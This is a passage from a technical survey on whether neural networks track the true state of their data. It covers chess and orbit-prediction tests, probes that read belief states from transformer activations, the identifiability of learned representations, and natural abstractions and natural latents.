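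The low distinction recall for shortest routes is partly a result of the test. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads the wrong way, so it would reject most legal continuations. Its training loss also doesn't constrain its predictions after a detour that never occurs in the data. Low compression is harder to attribute to the test, because the shortest way from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the car got there, apart from ties.

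The compression score can also be too strict. The random-walk model fails on half the pairs but still finds its way after many detours. A pair scores zero if the allowed continuations differ at all, even if the only difference is a turn with probability 1.1 percent after one past and 0.9 percent after the other.

In the same paper, language models solved small seating puzzles but did badly on the state test. GPT-4 answered every fully specified puzzle correctly, but its compression score was 0.21. The highest score among the eight models was 0.53.

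Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, avoid the probability threshold. They trained 24 chess models and looked for legal games in which a model's most likely next move is illegal. Their strongest opponent always plays whichever legal move makes the model give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

None of the 24 models passed. On ordinary test games, the models with the largest training sets made legal moves at least 99.75 percent of the time. But the opponent forced an illegal move in 97 percent of games against a model trained on 10 million random games. A model trained on 16 million human games failed in fewer than 40 percent of games that began with openings from its training data, but in 86 percent of those that began with 60 random legal moves. Many models also became unreliable as soon as a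 game ran past 150 moves, the maximum length in training, although the rules of chess do not depend on the move number.

A single illegal move proves that the model's predictions do not follow the exact state of the board, but it does not show how much of the state is missing, because an opponent that searches for errors will find even rare ones.

### Does the model generalize by the true state?

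A model might track the state well enough for its training task but not use it on a new one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this with an inductive bias probe, which looks at outputs rather than activations. They create many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the true state, train a copy of the model on each, and see how each copy extrapolates. If the model generalizes by state, it should give the same answers to inputs with the same state in every task, and often give different answers to inputs with different states.

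In the best-known experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In 100 small tasks based on this state, the model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

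Vafa and colleagues then trained the model to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit its predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, one of them proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state.

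This comparison has a weakness, because the simulation leaves out the pull between planets, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. A perfect predictor therefore doesn't need to keep that mass and could hardly work it out from the orbit, although the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion reveals their masses, and again got a wrong law.

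They also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced. Each model was given a list of positions with 10 of 450 force values filled in, but the prompt did not say that the values were forces. The models mostly filled in the remaining values poorly, and none of the resulting formulas was Newton's law.

In Othello, the model's answers depended more on which moves were legal than on the full board. It was more likely to give two different boards the same answer if they allowed the same moves. This is expected if the model's final vector holds mainly what it needs to predict the next token. In a simpler task, tracking a position on a short line, recurrent and state-space networks scored higher than the transformer. This also fits the theory, because those networks have no cache of earlier tokens.

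A low score does not prove that the information is missing. On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal states alike and 0.62 for separating different ones, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. But when both were then trained on a larger task, predicting which color has more tiles on the board, the pretrained model was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the model without pretraining. Pretraining had given the network useful information about the board that the scores do not capture. The scores also depend on the number of examples in each small task. Increasing that number from 10 to 500 lowered the pretrained transformer's score for equal states from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its score for different states from 0.36 to 0.85.

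In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit result to the model's design. The original transformer divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from data which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training. They then tested how well a linear readout of the activations could recover physical quantities. With only the last two positions as input, the readout recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and about 0.998 for the shape and orientation of the ellipse. The longer input also gave better predictions.

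Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler's finding that orbits are ellipses. In their simulation, however, the two summaries hold nearly the same information. The sun's pull is the same in every system, so a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse and position determine the velocity, apart from the direction of travel. The force depends only on the position. The networks differ in which quantities are easy to read from their activations. Liu and colleagues did not run the transfer test on these networks, so it is not known whether either one would apply Newton's law to a new task.

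## Reading the summary from a model's activations

The linear readout that recovered the force from the orbit networks is a probe, a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. If we know the source of the data, we can use a probe to look for the summary that a good predictor should keep:

1. Calculate the ideal summary for each input, for example the number of heads or the belief state.
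2. Run the inputs through the trained network, record its activations, and fit a probe that predicts the summary from them.
3. Test the probe on new inputs, and compare it with controls such as an untrained network or the raw recent tokens.
4. Change the activations so that the probe reads a different value, and check whether the network's predictions change to match.

Finding a summary in a model's activations can mislead, because the summary may carry the same information as something simpler. For the two-state source that stays in its state with probability 0.9, the next-symbol prediction determines the belief. Any network that predicts the next symbol well must therefore contain the belief in some form, whether or not it tracks hidden states. A stronger test compares pasts that lead to the same next-symbol prediction but different beliefs.

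A probe can also compute the summary itself. Suppose a network copies ten coin flips into ten separate entries of a vector, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A linear probe that gives each entry a weight of one recovers the number of heads, even though the network never computed it. One check is to probe for the individual flips too, because a network that kept only the count would have lost them.

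An untrained network is a useful control because its random layers still pass on information about recent tokens, which may be enough for a probe to reconstruct the belief. A trained network may also encode a quantity that its later layers never use, so testing whether they use it requires an intervention.

### Independent observations

Zhang and colleagues tested their argument about embeddings on three-layer transformers with 128-dimensional embeddings. They trained each one on 10,000 sequences of 500 observations from normal, Bernoulli or exponential distributions, with new parameters for every sequence. A linear probe on the last embedding recovered the sufficient statistics of 1,000 new sequences. It also worked on sequences from a different prior, such as normal data with means centered on 5 instead of 1.

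Recovering the mean of normal data from the activations is weak evidence that the network keeps the full summary, because the mean is also its best guess for the next value. Recovering the spread is stronger evidence. A linear probe recovered the higher moments of the posterior less accurately. A probe with a hidden layer did better, but it can also do more of the calculation itself.

Zhang and colleagues checked for memorization by probing the embedding at the tenth observation. The probe recovered the mean and standard deviation of the first ten values well. It also recovered the tenth value perfectly, but its estimates of the other nine were noisy. So a linear probe can't accurately recover all ten values from this vector, though the vector could still hold them in a more complicated form. The transformer's attention cache also keeps activations from all ten positions.

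For hidden Markov models with four states, the probe recovered the belief about the next state with 90.8 percent accuracy. From the same embedding, it recovered the next state in the most likely complete path with only 59.8 percent accuracy, but that path depended on a token the network had not yet received. Zhang and colleagues take such gaps as a sign that networks preferentially encode the predictive summary. The gap was much smaller once the network had received the token, with accuracies of 80.8 percent for the path and 86.5 percent for the updated belief.

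In another test, each sequence consisted of points drawn uniformly at random from one of 784 possible rectangles. With 50 points and a regular grid, the probe identified the rectangle 99.5 percent of the time. The full posterior has 784 entries, but the number of points and their four extreme coordinates determine it, so the network may have needed to keep only those five numbers.

### Belief states in the residual stream

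In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, the three-state source whose beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities in the exact belief. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, and a map fitted to 20 percent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 percent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, every point landed near the center of the triangle, so the regression does not produce the fractal by itself.

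Mess3 is a weak test of whether the network keeps more information than its next prediction needs, because the next-token probabilities alone determine the belief. A second experiment used a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. This source has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The beliefs could not all be read from the final layer, which only has to supply the next-token prediction, but they could be read from the activations of all layers together. Distances between the beliefs read from the network matched distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

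*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) found that controls can do as well as a trained network. X trained 15 two-layer transformers on sources with four hidden states, varying how much the symbols reveal about the state. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.93 in the easy case, 0.85 in the medium case and 0.78 in the hard case. The table gives the average divergence of the probe's reading from the true belief, so lower is better.

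| Probe reads from | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| Untrained network | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Last four tokens | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |

The high R² values therefore do not show that these networks learned to track beliefs. But each network had at most about 150 updates (1,200 sequences in batches of 256, for at most 30 passes), compared with about a million for the Mess3 transformer. Riechers and colleagues also used untrained networks as a control and found that they fit the beliefs much worse than trained ones.

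Longer training does not make the match perfect. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps. The probe's error and the excess prediction loss both kept falling, roughly as power laws. But in one network trained for 100 million steps, the probe's error rose at some point after 10 million steps, then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network converges to a summary slightly different from the exact belief, which a transformer of finite size cannot compute. The network could pass close to the exact belief on the way to that summary, which would explain why the error fell and then rose.

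### Probes that read well but do not steer

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, returned to the Mess3 transformer from 2024 and added the missing intervention. They made the smallest change to the activations that would make the probe read a chosen belief, then compared the network's next-token probabilities with those the belief implies. With an ordinary regression probe, the predictions hardly changed, even though the probe read the beliefs almost perfectly.

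The explanation lies in how regression sets its weights. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + penalty)

where ordinary regression has no penalty. A direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. A direction with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 gets a weight of 10, though the activations barely vary along it. A tiny push in that direction is then enough to change the probe's reading, and it leaves the directions that the network uses almost untouched. With a penalty of 0.01, the weights become 0.495 and 0.099. Regression with such a penalty is called ridge regression.

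In the Mess3 network, over 90 percent of the ordinary probe's squared weight was on one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which could be little more than rounding error.

| Probe on the Mess3 network | Error in reading the belief | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direction trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

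The more accurate probe therefore showed less well what the network uses. Testing on new inputs did not reveal this, because the ordinary probe still read held-out beliefs about ten times as accurately as the ridge probe. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by how well the interventions worked, which favored the ridge probe. But the plane it found was also fairly close to the one trained directly on interventions, at an angle of 29 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for the ordinary probe.

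The same thing happened when the researchers probed the language model Llama-2-7B for people's birth years. Changing the activations along the ordinary probe's direction had no effect, while changing them along the ridge probe's direction cut the error by about half.

A failed intervention may therefore mean that the probe found the wrong direction, not that the network ignores the belief. The successful intervention on Mess3 does not show that the network uses beliefs to prepare for later tokens, because the researchers intervened just before the output, where the belief is equivalent to the next-token prediction.

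### How attention builds a belief

Bayes's rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but an attention layer handles all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a transformer with a single layer does instead. In their account, attention computes a separate correction for each token and adds them up:

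π + Σ ( P(current state | token at position s) − π )

where π is the long-run distribution over the hidden states and the sum runs over the positions s so far.

For the two-state source that stays in its state with probability 0.9, π gives state A a probability of 0.5. A 1 at the latest step raises this by 0.182, and a 1 at the step before raises it by 0.145. After two 1s the sum is 0.827, but the exact belief is 0.781. After four 1s the sum is 1.04, which is too large to be a probability. The corrections overshoot because each is calculated as if the other tokens were unknown.

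In transformers trained on Mess3, the activations right after attention formed a different fractal from the one formed by the exact beliefs. The feed-forward layer then turned it into a close match. Someone who probed only the activations after attention might therefore conclude that the network had failed to learn the belief, when the feed-forward layer had yet to finish calculating it. The theory also predicted how quickly attention to earlier tokens fades. In one version of Mess3, the predicted attention is multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, and the trained attention weights were close to this.

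### Smaller vectors and separate parts

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on the Bloch Walk and Moon sources, for which a vector of three numbers can replace infinitely many hidden states. In both kinds of network, a linear map from the activations recovered this vector. The right target for a probe is therefore the smallest vector that predicts the future, rather than the hidden states the experimenter used to define the source.

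In 2026, Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers trained on their source with five independent parts keep one joint vector or a separate vector for each part. They counted the directions that account for 95 percent of the variance in the activations. A joint vector should give 135 directions, and separate vectors should give 10. The count fell from about 100 before training to 11 afterward. The directions for different parts were also nearly perpendicular. The dimensions for each part, counted separately, added up to 14, and all the parts together took up 12.

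The softmax may explain some of this. If the parts are independent, the probability of a token is a product of one factor per part, so its logarithm is a sum. A network that keeps the parts separate can add their contributions directly to the scores, while one that stores the joint vector would have to convert it first. Shai and colleagues found that even the lookup table for input tokens, which comes before any attention, had only about 12 significant dimensions.

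They then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate vectors no longer keep all the information. At every noise level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed there, but with more noise they gradually spread into more dimensions, which improved the predictions. A network may therefore use a simpler summary than the ideal one for part of its training. However, the measure leaves out the remaining 5 percent of the variance, which could still hold information about how the parts are related.

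### Pretrained models reading artificial data

The networks described so far learned from the same source they were tested on. A pretrained language model has to work out an unfamiliar source from its context. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number came close to the true distribution.

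The activations formed smooth curves, one for contexts with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100, and another for contexts with a mean of 500 and standard deviations from 20 to 200. Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to tell nine means apart. Accuracy rose from 0.87 at the earliest layer to 0.99 at the last, compared with 0.11 for guessing. A probe trained to separate two neighboring means worked only on nearby means, because the direction that corresponds to a larger mean changes along the curve.

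The probes' target was the true mean, not a sufficient statistic calculated from the context. With hundreds of numbers in the context, the two are almost the same, so this test cannot show whether the model keeps a running sum, a posterior or something else.

In a more revealing test, the researchers switched the mean of the data from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, keeping the standard deviation at 100. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to the new value. Its predicted spread widened, then returned to normal after about 300 tokens. An observer who kept the sum and sum of squares of all the numbers, and assumed that they came from one normal distribution, would still estimate a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196 after 300 numbers from the new source. The model therefore gives old data less weight, as a predictor should if sources can change, rather than relying on the textbook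 summary for a fixed normal source.

Sarfati and colleagues also tried to shift the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500. They moved its last-layer activations halfway along the straight line between the average activations for means of 300 and 700. The predicted mean reached 500, but the spread became much too large. When they followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100.

In an ideal softmax model, the straight line would have worked. Averaging two embeddings averages their scores, and if the scores describe two normal distributions with equal spread, their average describes a normal distribution halfway between them with the same spread. The line may have failed in the real model because training does little to correct the scores of very unlikely numbers. If no score fell more than 6 below the highest one, the model's predictions at 300 and 700 would still look normal,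 but the halfway distribution would have a standard deviation of almost 200. The final normalization step, which rescales the activations before the output, could also bend the path.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave 12 language models with up to 8 billion parameters sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions generally approached the ideal ones as the context grew, but no single known algorithm matched them on every source. This complicates the choice of a probe's target, because some of these algorithms keep a running belief and others keep only a window of recent tokens.

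Dai and colleagues also trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on a single hidden Markov model, and found that its attention concentrated on a few recent tokens. Its output weights nearly matched the best linear predictor from the last eight tokens. The belief was the ideal summary, but a window of recent tokens was good enough. In the pretrained models, the researchers found information in early layers that later computation bypassed, so a successful probe of those layers would not have shown what drives the predictions.

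A network may favor one sufficient statistic even when the theory allows several. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines whether an internal vector encodes the posterior over the tasks seen in training or the frequencies of pairs of neighboring symbols. It compares how well a linear decoder can read each from the vector, and finds no sign that training optimized the vector for the pair frequencies.

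A belief can also be spread across tokens and layers, so that a small intervention misses most of it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned to make recommendations by Bayesian reasoning. Editing its belief at one position and one layer had no effect on the recommendation. When the edit covered several tokens and layers 18 to 25, the model's recommendations matched those required by Bayes's rule with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This measure gives equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not.

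### A hidden variable planted in text

Nobody can calculate the ideal belief for ordinary text, because nobody knows all its hidden variables. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a known one. A language model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and at each token the push kept its direction with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of the two neighbors. Because Jerpelea could calculate the probability of each token under each direction, Bayes's rule gave the exact belief about which direction was active.

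Jerpelea then trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone and fitted a ridge probe to its activations. The control was another transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven instead of only to a neighbor.

| | R² for the belief | Active direction identified |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Trained on jumps to any direction | 0.41 | 52% |
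| Ideal observer | 1 | 76.2% |

Guessing would identify the direction 12.5 percent of the time, so the network clearly picked up the hidden variable. But most of the R² does not depend on learning how the variable moves. The control did nearly as well because the recent tokens alone often reveal the active direction. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to learning the ring. In support of this, the two networks performed equally well before the first switch in each document, when the order of the directions cannot help.

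To test whether the network also arranges the eight directions in a ring internally, Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction. The eight averages formed a ring in the right order, but this could have been an artifact of the averaging. Just after a switch, the activations still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbor, so averaging over all tokens pulls neighbors together even if the network does not arrange the directions in a ring.

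To remove the artefact, Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch. The ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation, but a targeted search still found a plane in which the averages followed the ring. This plane accounted for 38 percent of their variance. Eight averages vary in at most seven dimensions and a ring takes up two, so a random ordering would account for 29 percent on average. The effect is modest, but it is unlikely to be chance, because the true order fit better than all 2,519 other possible orders. In the control networks, the true order did not fit unusually well.

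### Searching larger models for beliefs

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for representations of beliefs in Gemma-2-9B, a model of ordinary text, with no calculated beliefs to compare them with. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson grouped these features and looked for groups whose activations fill a triangle or a tetrahedron, the shapes that beliefs about three or four hidden states would form. On a small transformer with a known source, the method recovered all five parts, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma, it found 13 candidate groups.

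A triangle can also appear when three features mark three kinds of context without representing a belief. Levinson therefore tested whether a position inside the triangle predicts the next token better than any single feature does. Five of the 13 candidates passed on at least one set of samples, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. This is weak evidence, because all three random groups would fail about a quarter of the time even if such groups passed as often as the candidates.

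The interventions gave less clear results. Levinson pushed the activations toward a corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text fit that corner's description. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.42 for the candidates and from 0.15 to 0.36 for the random groups. The highest-scoring group has corners that seem to stand for first, second and third person. It had also passed the prediction test, but only near the corners, not in the middle of the triangle, where a mixed belief should matter most.

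Other work on large models measures predictive information without testing for a particular summary. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a linear map at every layer of eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two largest models, the map at the first layer already ranked the model's eventual top token first about 20 percent of the time. The map itself may account for part of this, since it was trained on 226 million tokens and could have learned which words tend to follow which. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a task in which a model has to keep a count of characters, which is closer to a sufficient statistic. Levinson describes the counts as lying on curved surfaces, much like the means in Llama.

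None of these experiments compares a calculated belief with the activations of a frontier model. Jerpelea's method could in principle be used at that scale, but it requires training a new model on the altered text. The closest available test for an existing model is to put output from an artificial source in its context, as Sarfati and colleagues did. This tests how the model handles that source rather than what it keeps when it reads ordinary text.

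## Judging whether two predictors hold compatible summaries

Suppose two separately trained networks both predict the same source perfectly. Each must hold a sufficient summary, from which the minimal one can in principle be calculated, so the networks share at least the information in the minimal summary. But they may store it in different forms, and a probe fitted to one network may be useless on the other. Applying what we learn about one network to another therefore also requires a practical way to translate between their representations.

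### Shared information that nobody can use

Chan, Lang and Jenner give an extreme example in *Natural Abstractions*. A one-way permutation is a reversible scrambling that is easy to carry out but, as far as anyone knows, too hard to undo. If one system stores x and another stores the scrambled value s(x), they hold the same information because each value determines the other, but someone who has only s(x) cannot work out x in practice.

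For example, let s(x) be the remainder when 2^x is divided by 11. The numbers 1 to 10 become 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, and anyone can recover x from s(x) by looking at this list. Cryptography has long relied on nobody being able to do the same with suitable numbers hundreds of digits long.

A predictor has to calculate predictions from what it stores, so it can't scramble everything beyond recovery. But suppose the past reveals x, and the future depends on x only through s(x), where s is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. One predictor might store x and compute s(x) when needed, while another stores only s(x). Both predict equally well, but only the first predictor's summary can feasibly be translated into the other's.

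People who say that different minds learn the same concepts usually mean that translating between the minds' concepts is fairly easy. Mutual information doesn't measure this, because it ignores how much computation the translation takes. Wentworth agreed with the criticism and said the encoding of abstractions had become the main focus of the work. Chan, Lang and Jenner point to a version of information theory that accounts for computing limits, but expect that using it here would take significant further work.

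### Equal predictions

In its final vector, a language model can't scramble the information it uses for the next token, because each token's score is a weighted sum of that vector's entries. This leads to a theorem known as linear identifiability, which several groups proved before Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, took it as their starting point. Suppose two models have embeddings with M entries each and give the same next-token probabilities in every context. If their outputs are diverse enough, there is a single invertible matrix A such that, for every context x,

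f(x) = A·f′(x)

To prove this, choose a reference token y₀. Equal probabilities imply equal log-odds, so

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

We now pick M tokens whose difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent. They give M linear equations for the M entries of f(x), and solving these expresses f(x) as a linear function of f′(x). The coefficients do not depend on x, so the same function works for every context.

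For example, suppose two models share a vocabulary of "Berlin", "Bonn" and "Paris", with "Paris" as the reference. The difference vectors for "Berlin" and "Bonn" are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and (1, 1) and (0, 1) in the second. If both models give log-odds against "Paris" of 5 for "Berlin" and 2 for "Bonn", the first model's embedding must be (5, 2) and the second's must be (3, 2). In every context, adding the second entry of the second model's embedding to its first entry gives the first model's embedding.

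"Diverse enough" means the embeddings and the difference vectors each vary in all M dimensions. This requires more than M tokens, which a vocabulary of 50,000 usually provides. Without diversity, an embedding could have an entry that no token's score depends on, and the two models could store unrelated information there.

If the theorem applies, linear probes can recover the same quantities from both embeddings. The theorem covers only the final vector, and Nielsen and colleagues describe extending it to earlier layers as an open problem.

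### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can be as close as we like in Kullback–Leibler divergence while their embeddings remain far from any linear relation. Their construction rearranges the labels. Here is a small version with two-dimensional embeddings and four labels, whose unembeddings all have length ρ:

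| Label | Direction in model 1 | Direction in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | East | East |
| B | North | West |
| C | West | North |
| D | South | South |

In both models, the embedding of each input has length 1 and points in the direction of the correct label. No linear map turns one set of embeddings into the other, because the embeddings for A and C are opposite in model 1 and at right angles in model 2, and a linear map would keep them opposite. The best linear map accounts for only half of the variation.

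The predictions differ only in how they rank the wrong labels. After an input of type A, model 1 assigns B a higher probability than C, and model 2 does the reverse. As ρ grows, all the wrong labels become very improbable, so the divergence falls from 0.19 bits at ρ = 3 to 0.0007 bits at ρ = 10, while the embeddings don't change.

When Nielsen and colleagues raised the length from 3 to 18 in their simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when each embedding is a linear function of the other, never exceeded about 0.001. If each input has only one correct label, two such models can also both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss. Text often resembles this case, because in many contexts only a few next tokens are plausible.

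To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes. In one training run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. Their predictions also differed considerably, with a divergence of about 1.1 in natural-log units, nearly as large as the loss. The experiment shows that about equally good models can arrange their classes differently, but it doesn't show that models with nearly equal predictions can have different embeddings.

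Larger networks may be more consistent with one another. In another experiment, Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points in a plane by their angle from the center. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with over 90 percent accuracy. The wider networks had more similar predictions and embeddings.

Nielsen and colleagues restore the guarantee with a stricter distance, which compares how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels and takes the worst case rather than a probability-weighted average. If two models are within ε of each other by this measure, the dissimilarity of their embeddings, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in the embedding. The bound is informative only if it is below 1, so ε must be under 0.25 for an embedding with two entries and under about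 0.00024 for one with 2,048. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 models was about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace this with a simpler measure, the logit distance. It is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' scores after shifting each set to average zero. A small logit distance guarantees nearly linear agreement between the models' representations. In the four-label example the distance is 1.41ρ, so it grows with ρ while the divergence shrinks.

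A small divergence does limit the logit distance if every probability is at least some positive τ. The squared distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. For a language model, the bound is therefore useful only if the divergence is far below a millionth.

The follow-up paper also tested how this affects probes. The researchers trained teacher networks to recognize 33 kinds of birds and 33 visual attributes, such as the color of the crest. They then trained student networks to imitate only the teachers' predictions about the kind of bird.

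| Network | Kind of bird | Attribute, by linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Student trained on divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Student trained on squared score differences | 92% | 72% |
| Student trained on absolute score differences | 92% | 75% |

Guessing would identify the attribute 3 percent of the time. A student can therefore match its teacher on the task while losing nearly everything a linear probe could read from the teacher. The comparison does not cleanly test the theorem, because the students trained on score differences also ended up closer to their teachers in divergence. The researchers have not yet run the experiment on language models.

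### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Linear identifiability is about two vectors that feed the same kind of output layer. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a broader claim about concepts: the world can be summarized with much less information than it contains, and many different minds learn roughly the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions* splits the hypothesis into parts, using a spinning gear as an example. Some minds may track the gear's speed and others its temperature, but none tracks the motion of one particular atom. Minds also track speed and temperature themselves rather than arbitrary mixtures of the two. Finally, a general-purpose mind can learn a concept it lacks, as someone who has never seen snow can learn what it is from a few examples.

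The main reason to expect this is that most details have no predictable effect at a distance. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, but the movement of each hair has no effect the mouse could predict. Animals and machines with many different goals would need the same few facts.

Nate Soares, who shares the hope behind the hypothesis, illustrates it with the problem of predicting one particle's velocity in a box of gas after a long time. Someone with near-perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and an enormous computer could calculate that velocity. With anything less, the best available prediction is a standard distribution whose width depends on the average energy per particle. A mind somewhat cleverer than a human physicist would not discover a second quantity that improves the prediction a little, so even a superintelligence would need energy or something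 equivalent.

For this target, the energy is in effect a sufficient statistic of the starting conditions for any predictor that can't simulate the gas exactly. Soares hopes that concepts such as "tree" and "window" play a similar role, but notes that they are much more complicated and that the universe, unlike the gas, is not in equilibrium. The choice of target also matters, since someone predicting the particle's velocity a moment from now would do better to keep its current velocity.

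### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be certain that its concept is a function of another agent's. They split the data into parts, here X₁ and X₂, and define two properties of a hidden variable:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the variable.
- Redundancy: one can calculate the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

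A natural latent has both properties. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium, the temperature is very nearly a natural latent. We can determine it from either region, and once we know it, the details of one region give no further information about the other.

The main theorem is that a variable Λ with the mediation property determines every variable Λ′ with the redundancy property. Given Λ, the two parts are independent. But Λ′ is a function of either part alone, and two independent quantities can be certain to agree only if they are constant. So once we know Λ, Λ′ can take only one value.

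The theorem still holds approximately if the properties do. Let ε_med be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty, in bits, that either part leaves about Λ′. The uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is then at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

The translation theorem follows from the main theorem. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between the parts by a hidden variable with the mediation property. Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If it is, the main theorem applies with Bob's variable as Λ and Alice's as Λ′. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself, since each trivially has the mediation property, so Alice can be certain only if her variable is a function of each, which makes it a natural latent. If both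 agents use natural latents, each can calculate the other's.

A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited memory will therefore tend to store natural latents, but they do not prove it.

### A coin in two batches

A coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first, is flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias has the mediation property exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. Wentworth and Lorell compare the bias with the median of a batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Someone who sees only the second batch can usually name the majority side in the first, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias determines the first batch's majority to within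 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and counting them separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.041 bits.

However, the majority side is not a natural latent, because it accounts for too little of the information the two batches share. They share about 3.9 bits, and still share about 2.9 once we know the majority side in the first batch.

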